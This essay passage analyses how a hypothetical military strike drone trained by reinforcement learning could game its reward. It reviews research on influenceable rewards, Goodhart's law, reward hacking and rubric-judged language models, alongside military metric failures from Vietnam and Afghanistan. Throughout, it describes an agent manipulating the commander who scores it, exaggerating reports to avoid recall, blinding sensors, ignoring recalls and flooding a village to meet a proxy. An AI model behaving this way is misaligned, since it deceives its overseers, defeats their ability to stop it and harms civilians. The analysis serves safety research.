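Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, studied this problem in general. The usual model of reinforcement learning has a single fixed reward function. Theirs adds θ, a person's state of mind, which covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. A person in state θ judges each step by a reward function R_θ. The situation s and the state of mind then change together, with probability

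T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

where a is the agent's action, and s′ and θ′ are the new situation and state of mind. Because the action affects θ′, the agent can change the person who judges it.

In one example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first Bob would score this at −100, but once he believes them he scores it at +100. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, one loss followed by two gains gives a positive total, so it does best by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues proved for a simple class of cases that if influencing a person leads to a higher average reward, an agent that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to influence them.

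They compared eight answers to the question of whose view should count. The last column of the table applies each one to the bridge.

| Notion of alignment | Whose view scores the agent | What could happen at the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The drone gains by keeping the commander in favour of a strike |
| Final reward | The person at the end | The drone gains by persuading the commander afterwards that the strike was right |
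| Initial reward | The person at the start | The launch purpose is locked in, and a recall is only a loss |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at each moment without the agent | The score ignores anything the commander learned from the drone |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the agent may not alter how their views develop | The drone may have to withhold useful reports |
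| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | The drone can't plan for dawn, and can still mislead in a single message |
| Privileged reward | One view that the designers choose as correct | The designers have to decide which view of the strike is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every view the person could come to hold | The drone never strikes if the commander could come to oppose it |

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues proposed, allows a course of action only if every possible version of the person likes it at least as much as having the agent do nothing. Among those, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This avoids favouring any version over the others, but doing nothing may be the only option left.

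Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious. Their deliberately simple examples prove that each notion can fail, but don't show how often it would. The bridge case is also easier than some of theirs, because the commander's wishes usually change with the position of the column, which a simulator can check whatever the drone reports. A privileged reward based on the facts is therefore fairly easy to defend. It is harder to defend when the commander's aims change, as they might after a ceasefire.

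Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied agents that are still learning what their reward is while they act. They call the learning process "riggable" if the agent can push the reward it expects to learn in a particular direction. An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter standard, because the reward depends only on facts about the world:

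P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

R is a possible reward function, h is everything the agent has done and observed, and the sum runs over possible worlds μ. The agent's actions can help it learn which world it is in, but can't change which reward is correct in that world.

An agent can still influence an unriggable process. In one example, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black at chess. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded for losing instead of winning. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process isn't riggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its goal.

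The experiment used a small grid world in which a child can ask a parent whether to become a banker, worth 10 points, or a doctor, worth 1. If the child asks neither parent, its reward stays an equal mixture of the two. When both parents would have said "doctor", the child learned to become a banker without asking. It scored 4.9 under the mixed reward but −0.1 under the reward the parents would have chosen. A drone whose reward depended on the commander's latest message could likewise learn not to ask whether the strike was still wanted.

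Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual remedy, which they compare to telling an agent to maximise whatever reward people would have written in an envelope if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but that doesn't change what people would have written.

In the bridge scenario, the simulator could run headquarters twice, once with the drone's reports and once with its unedited video. The scorer would use the recall decision from the video run. If the recall rates stay the same, the honest drone still averages 8.73 points, but the one that exaggerates averages 7.79 because strikes that headquarters would have called off now score −50. This method also keeps the useful information in the drone's reports, which the natural shifts reward would discard.

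This remedy needs a simulated headquarters that reacts to reports much as a real one would. If the headquarters never read the drone's reports, the drone couldn't learn to manipulate it, but it wouldn't learn to report honestly either. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. If a recall can change the drone's reward, developers have to decide exactly how before training starts.

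### When a higher headquarters disagrees

In one version of the parent example, the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", so the agent can choose its own reward by choosing whom to ask. It asks the mother even if that loses a point under both rewards, because it still scores 9, compared with 1 for asking the father. A drone that could ask either the battalion or the brigade whether to strike could choose its reward in the same way, so its designers need to decide in advance whose answer counts.

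Doctrine tries to prevent such conflicts during planning. ALSSA expects a commander's end state and objectives to fit within those of the higher headquarters, and it expects assessment staff to align their plan with the higher headquarters' assessment plan where one exists. If that works, a scorer built from the brigade's end state also serves the higher headquarters.

The two can still disagree during the mission. The brigade may have changed its plan without the battalion knowing, or the battalion may have better information about the column. A sensible default is to let either headquarters stop the strike, since the drone can't undo one. If each headquarters has the same error rates as the one in the original scenario, and their errors are independent, the drone averages 8.63 points when either can recall it, 8.57 when only one can, and 8.51 when both must agree. Letting either headquarters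 recall the drone leads to more mistaken recalls, but they do less harm than the late strikes this rule prevents. Most of this small advantage would disappear if both headquarters relied on the same faulty intelligence.

This arithmetic assumes that both commanders want the same thing and disagree only about where the column is. If the battalion wants the bridge down for its own defence and the brigade wants it standing for an advance, knowing where the column is won't resolve their disagreement. The chain of command gives the decision to the brigade, so the scorer should use the brigade's purpose, and a signed order from the brigade should be able to overrule a recall from the battalion. Developers would need to simulate such disagreements in training, because otherwise the drone has no way to learn whose order to follow.

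## Whether the reward is still gamed when the target is the purpose

Even after developers settle on the brigade's purpose, a scorer can't measure it directly. It has to use a measurable stand-in, called a proxy, such as the number of enemy tanks across the river at dawn. An agent games the proxy when it scores well on it but fails at the purpose. Most researchers call this reward hacking.

A sceptic can argue that an end-state reward makes gaming worse. A photograph shows whether the bridge is down but not whether destroying it served the commander, which depends on where the column was heading, what the brigade planned to do and what else the strike damaged. Each of these needs its own measure, and every measure has errors that the agent can learn to exploit. The developers might not notice, because their main evidence that a flight served the purpose is the score itself. Project Ploughshares'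 *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, a 2025 commentary, warns that a military agent rewarded on proxy metrics could ignore rare cases or learn to deceive its evaluators.

The reply is that a completion reward goes wrong even without gaming, because it rewards the agent for striking late and avoiding recalls. With the original numbers, an end-state reward encourages neither behavior. A broader target can also make an agent careful if the agent is unsure of the details and avoids actions that might turn out badly.

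### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

| Kind | How the measure and the goal come apart | At the bridge |
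|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses lucky errors | The top-rated flights include many that the raters overrated |
| Extremal | The highest scores lie outside the range where anyone checked the measure | Raters only ever saw attacks on the bridge, and training finds a different target |
| Causal | The measure and the goal went together for some other reason | Early strikes used to succeed because the column was in plain view, and rewarding early strikes doesn't make it easier to see |
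| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the measure | The drone blinds the sensor that counts tanks |

The simplest model of the regressional kind is M = G + noise, where G is the goal and M is the measure. If the goal and the noise both follow a bell curve and vary equally, a flight that scores 20 points above average on the measure is likely to be only about 10 points above average on the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant say no inexact measure can avoid this. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), though, this kind is the easiest to deal with, because Bayes' rule can correct for it. Developers who know how noisy their raters are can discount high scores accordingly.

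Rare but very large scoring errors are more dangerous than small, frequent ones. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when errors follow a bell curve, a measure becomes less useful at the highest scores, but those scores don't go with worse results. They do if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme successes. A scorer that is slightly wrong about every flight may therefore be safer than one that is right about 9,999 flights and scores the next far too high.

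### The dam upstream

So far, the drone has had only one target. Suppose the developers take intent seriously and let it choose its own. There is a dam upstream, with a village below it. Breaching the dam would flood the crossing for most of the night, and the water would drain before dawn, leaving the bridge standing.

The weighted formula for the end state, R = 10N + 50A, gives 10 points if no enemy armour is across the river at dawn and 50 if the brigade can still advance. The flood satisfies both conditions whether or not the column was coming. It scores 10 points more than doing nothing if the column is coming, and the same if the column has turned back. The formula has no term for the village, whose loss the commander counts as −200 in the last column of the table, also an illustrative number.

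| Policy | Completion reward | End-state formula, compared with doing nothing | What the commander wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strike the bridge and ignore recalls | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Strike the bridge unless recalled | 0.887 | 8.57 | 8.57 |
| Breach the dam and ignore recalls | 0 | 9 | −191 |

Training on the end-state formula would teach the drone to flood the village on every mission. A recall wouldn't stop it, because flooding the village never scores worse than stopping. Penalising attacks after a recall wouldn't help much either, since the drone could breach the dam before headquarters had time to send the recall. Under the completion reward, the drone would have left the dam alone. This is the sceptic's strongest example, because the broader reward led to a far worse outcome than the narrow one.

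Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a precise test for when this can happen. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁ is a policy's average score under the proxy, and J₂ is its average score under what the designer really wants. The proxy is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises J₁ but lowers J₂, and unhackable if no such pair exists.

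Both rewards in the table fail the test. The completion reward scores ignoring recalls higher than obeying them, and the end-state formula scores breaching the dam higher than striking the bridge. If the developers give the drone a closed list of targets containing only the bridge, the last row no longer applies. The end-state formula then ranks the remaining policies exactly as the commander would, but the completion reward still ranks them incorrectly.

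Skalse and colleagues use a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms to illustrate how much a reward can safely omit. Rewarding the robot for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe, even though the reward leaves out the kitchen. Rewarding it only for the attic is unsafe, because it would score higher by cleaning only the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms. In this example, an omission is harmless as long as everything left out matters less in total than any one thing the reward includes. In the village case, what the reward leaves out matters far more than this condition allows.

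Their main theorem is that if a policy may choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats every policy as equally good. Even a slightly wrong weight is enough to make a proxy hackable. Suppose an officer writes 40 instead of 50 as the value of the brigade's advance. A drone that always strikes the bridge then scores 5, and one that strikes on only half of the missions without a recall scores about 4.3. Under the commander's own values, the first drone scores 4 and the second about 4.3, so the order is reversed.

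That mistake would do no harm, because striking unless recalled is still the best policy under either weight. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a less strict definition, which requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the behaviour of some ordinary base policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, hacking occurs when the policy that scores best on the proxy does worse than the base policy on the true reward.

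If the base policy at the bridge is to strike unless recalled, the end-state formula matches the commander's wishes perfectly on its flights, because none of them touches the dam. Yet the best policy under that formula lowers the value to the commander from 8.57 to −191. The completion reward matches the commander's wishes less well on the same flights, but the best policy under it lowers the value only to 4. Close agreement on the base policy's flights is therefore a poor guide to the results of training, which favors flights that score higher under the reward.

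### What the reward leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied what happens to things the reward omits, like the village. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the robot's reward includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. They proved that if the robot's optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could still trade a little of an omitted attribute for more of a rewarded one.

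The person can end up far worse off than at the start if too much of any one attribute eventually does more harm than good, and if the attributes left out of the reward can fall far enough. The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward only two of them. Whichever two they choose, total value rises at first, then falls below where it began.

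The dam is a crude example of this. In a more typical case, a drone might learn to approach low over a town because this raises its chance of hitting the bridge from 95% to 96%. The reward would include the extra percentage point but not the risk to the people underneath. Developers would probably be pleased to see the hit rate improve.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. In the first, the robot leaves unmentioned attributes as they are, but it is hard to protect a long list of things nobody has written down. In the second, a person updates the reward at regular intervals and switches the robot off if necessary. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and doesn't interfere with the updates. A breached dam floods a village too quickly for people to react, so the updates would have to come between rounds of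 training, when a commander could watch a replay, see the flood and have the developers add the village to the formula.

The drone could also spare the village if it were uncertain about what the commander wanted. Inverse reward design treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted. If the drone put the chance that the commander minded the flood at just over 0.2%, it would prefer the bridge, because 0.2% of 200 points is about the whole advantage of the dam. Developers could get a similar result in training by scoring each episode with a reward drawn at random from several that the commander might have meant. It would be enough for the reward to count the village in one episode in 400. But someone still has to think of the village and put it in the simulator, because uncertainty about whether the advance is worth 40 or 50 points would not protect it.

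The theorem of Skalse and colleagues implies that a reward for a narrow task will almost always be hackable with respect to the developers' broader values, so using one risks behaviour that violates those values. Avoiding this would require a reward that captures the broad values themselves, which may be intractable. An end-state reward captures more of them than a task-completion reward does, but far from all, so the conclusion applies to both. Skalse and colleagues suggest restricting the available policies, limiting optimization or using methods other than reward, and they recommend testing any policy trained on a learned reward before deployment.

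### What gaming would look like

The dam is an example of meeting the measured conditions by means the commander would reject. The drone could also influence the assessment by exaggerating the column's progress to prevent a recall or, if the scorer relied on the drone's camera to count tanks, by pointing the camera away from the ford.

A less obvious form of gaming is to interpret the purpose so that continuing always serves it. An agent built on a language model could argue that the column might come back, or that another might use the bridge next week, so destroying the bridge still keeps enemy armour from crossing. A policy trained only in the simulator doesn't make arguments, but it would also learn to continue if the judge were lenient. With the original numbers, the judge would have to excuse about four in five late strikes before ignoring every recall brought more reward than obeying.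 The drone could do better than ignoring every recall by learning which late strikes the judge excuses and making only those.

| Form of gaming | Under a completion reward | How to detect it | Under an end-state reward | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretching the goal | Damages one span, which the code counts as a destroyed bridge | Inspect the bridge | Treats a retreating column as likely to return | Test it on cases where every reasonable reading favours stopping |
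| Steering the assessment | Makes the damage sensor report a hit after a miss | Use a second sensor | Exaggerates how close the column is | Compare its reports with unedited video |
| Using means the commander would reject | Dives early so that no recall can arrive | Compare strike times in simulators with and without recalls | Breaches the dam | Have people review the highest-scoring flights for harm the scorer doesn't measure |

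Checking for gaming under a completion reward mostly means checking physical facts. Under an end-state reward, developers also need to check whether the purpose was achieved, using people or models whose judgements played no part in training. The sceptic is right that this is harder to audit. Developers also have to repeat the check, because further training can lead the policy to errors in the reward that its first version never encountered.

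### Models trained against rubrics

The closest experiments use language models that answer questions in medicine and science. Developers often train these models with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. Another language model judges which criteria an answer meets. Scoring a flight against a written intent would work in much the same way, although none of these experiments involved a weapon.

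In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with either a weak judge or a strong one. The weak judge agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, and the strong judge agreed on 92% of both. The panel took no part in the training. Every 25 steps, the researchers counted how many of the criteria newly credited by the judge were rejected by all three panel models.

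| Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong judge | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the model was mostly learning to satisfy the judge. The training score kept rising, so developers who watched only that score would have thought the model was steadily improving. On an outside medical test, the model's results peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gains. Models with two and four times as many parameters showed the same pattern.

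The judges' most common error, about a third of all cases, was to credit a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. This is worrying when the end state requires both keeping the column back and leaving the brigade able to advance, because a judge that checked only for tanks would pass every late strike. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

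A better judge did not solve the whole problem. In the medical run with the strong judge, panel members using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but the same kind of judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they compared them without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

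Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and only 9% on things it should avoid or get right. During training, the share of "contain" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid or get right" criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Listing the facts an answer needs is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. A statement of intent has the same weakness, because it describes the conditions the commander wants but not most of the unacceptable ways of reaching them.

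The researchers ran each configuration only once, and language models, which could share blind spots, gave the final verdicts. The link to the rubrics' contents is only a correlation. Still, the gap between the two comparisons is large, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory predicts such a gap for qualities that a reward leaves out.

Wang, Hao and colleagues at Tsinghua University (2026) planted known biases in a judge to learn when gaming starts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they added half a point whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They tried four biases on each of two kinds of task, and the model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight settings. The table gives the model's test scores for both kinds of task.

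| | Following instructions | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Trained without a planted bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Judge favours particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Judge favours self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Judge favours a certain format | 27.3 | No gaming |
| Judge favours blessings | No gaming | 43.2 |

In four of the six gamed runs, the model ended up worse than before training, which fits the definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*. In the other two, it improved slightly despite gaming the judge. Gaming can therefore reduce the benefit of training without leaving the model worse than it started.

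On the instruction tasks, the model began exploiting the preference for particular words at about step 116 and the preference for self-praise at about step 478. Biases took hold earlier when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers, perhaps because training reinforced both together. At the bridge, a strike is the right choice nine times out of ten, so a model would easily find a judge's bias towards strikes. In the two settings where the model did not game the reward, the favoured features were rare, and the researchers suspect that longer training would have uncovered those biases too.

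Some fixes help a little. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes randomly removing some of the criteria at each step, so that the model never trains against the same rubric for long. Removing 30% to 50% worked best. A stronger judge's scores rose by up to 3% on one test and 7% on another, and the gap between the two judges' scores shrank. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing a rubric's defects before training. Removing criteria at random couldn't protect the village, because none of them mentions it. Repairing the rubric could protect it if whoever made the repairs considered what else the drone might attack.

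Reward models have the same problem. *RubricArmor* summarises earlier work finding that optimizing against one eventually lowers the score from a more reliable model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) warned that its measurements might not hold for agents able to manipulate the reward model deliberately, which the models of the time were too weak to do. Models have become far more capable since, so the gradual declines measured then may be a poor guide to a weapon agent built on a current model.

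It would be simpler to tell an agent to pursue the intended goal and not the score. The rubric experiments don't show whether this works, because the researchers varied the judges and tasks but not the instructions to the model. The nearest evidence is from the shutdown tests, where clearer instructions worked much better on some models than on others. Those tests measured whether models that had already been trained resisted a stop order, not whether models gamed a judge during training. If a judge keeps rewarding late strikes, each round of training also pushes the agent away from following the instruction.

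### Counting bodies and hamlets

Armies have long tried to measure progress toward their own purposes, though with people rather than trained agents. The best-known failure is the body count in Vietnam. The American strategy from 1966 was to kill enemy fighters faster than the enemy could replace them. *Are We Winning?* (Mushen and Schroden, 2014) reports that the number of enemy dead was the main measure of progress until 1968. Units inflated their counts to satisfy headquarters, and some included civilians. Even accurate counts would have been a poor guide to whether the United States was defeating the insurgency.

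A body count resembles a completion reward because it measures the task. The Hamlet Evaluation System was closer to an end-state reward because it was supposed to show how much of the countryside was under control, which was nearer to the purpose of the Vietnam War. Being closer to the purpose didn't make the measurement reliable. Each month, the system scored 11,000 to 13,000 hamlets on six factors. Analysts combined the scores into one number for the whole country, which lost the local details that would have explained it.

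*No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a dissertation by a US Army officer, argues that the Army measured more than body counts in Vietnam, contrary to the common view. In February 1966, Washington also gave General William Westmoreland, the American commander there, the goals of raising the share of people living in secure areas and denying the enemy its bases. According to the History News Network, his headquarters gathered figures on many subjects, including the training of South Vietnamese troops, economic projects and, later, the attitudes of villagers. Although the measures included the war's purpose, Westmoreland believed that destroying enemy forces had to come first, and he put most of the effort into that part, which was the easiest to count.

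The comparison with a trained agent is limited. Officers inflated their counts to please superiors. A policy has no such motive, though training will reinforce false reports if they score well. Nobody in Saigon knew the true state of 12,000 hamlets, whereas a simulator stores the position of every tank. Daddis contrasts Vietnam with Normandy in 1944, where the ground Allied troops had taken was a fairly good measure of progress. Stopping a column at a river is more like Normandy, while an end state such as "the population feels secure" would be more like Vietnam and much harder to train on.

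In Afghanistan, the NATO-led force set up an assessment group in 2009 that combined many measures into weighted averages, much as the end-state formula does. The group's head said, "Our metrics suck." General Stanley McChrystal then gave more weight to commanders' written judgements, and in 2010 General David Petraeus returned to mostly numerical assessments. Mushen and Schroden also found that in recent wars some senior commanders had chosen metrics and shaped assessments to support the message they wanted to send. A drone could steer its assessment in a similar way, but only by influencing the measures its developers give it, whereas these commanders could choose their own.

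By then, General James Mattis, who led the U.S. Joint Forces Command, had rejected the idea behind such systems. Effects-based operations was a method of planning backwards from the effects a commander wanted, with numerical measures to track them. In 2008, Mattis banned the term and its methods from the command's training and doctrine. He argued in *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations* that the method treated war as predictable, even though the enemy thinks and adapts. He also argued that it required more knowledge than headquarters could get and encouraged them to micromanage. He cited Israel's 2006 war with Hezbollah, after which reviewers blamed the Israeli army's poor performance partly on its reliance on these ideas.

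Mushen and Schroden write that the ban left few alternatives for assessing operations, which hurt the effort in Afghanistan. The Air Force never fully gave up the banned approach, and *The Assault on EBO*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes an Air Force general who still supported it as a way of thinking about operations.

Mattis made an exception for what he called closed systems, such as power grids, railways and road networks, where planners can measure the effects of a strike. A bridge is part of a road network, so a simulator can predict fairly well how losing it will affect traffic, but it can't predict nearly as well what the column's commander will do next. An end-state reward depends most on its designers' guesses when it has to account for the enemy commander's response, and a policy can learn to exploit simulated behavior that a real enemy wouldn't show.

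The doctrine of intent gives less support to an end-state reward than it might seem to. Mattis wanted to replace effects with mission-type orders and a clear commander's intent, and a reward formula is close to what he dismissed as "an algebraic approach to measuring effects". His alternative relies on subordinates who already understand much of what the order leaves out. For example, a lieutenant sent to stop the column wouldn't normally need to be told not to drown a village.
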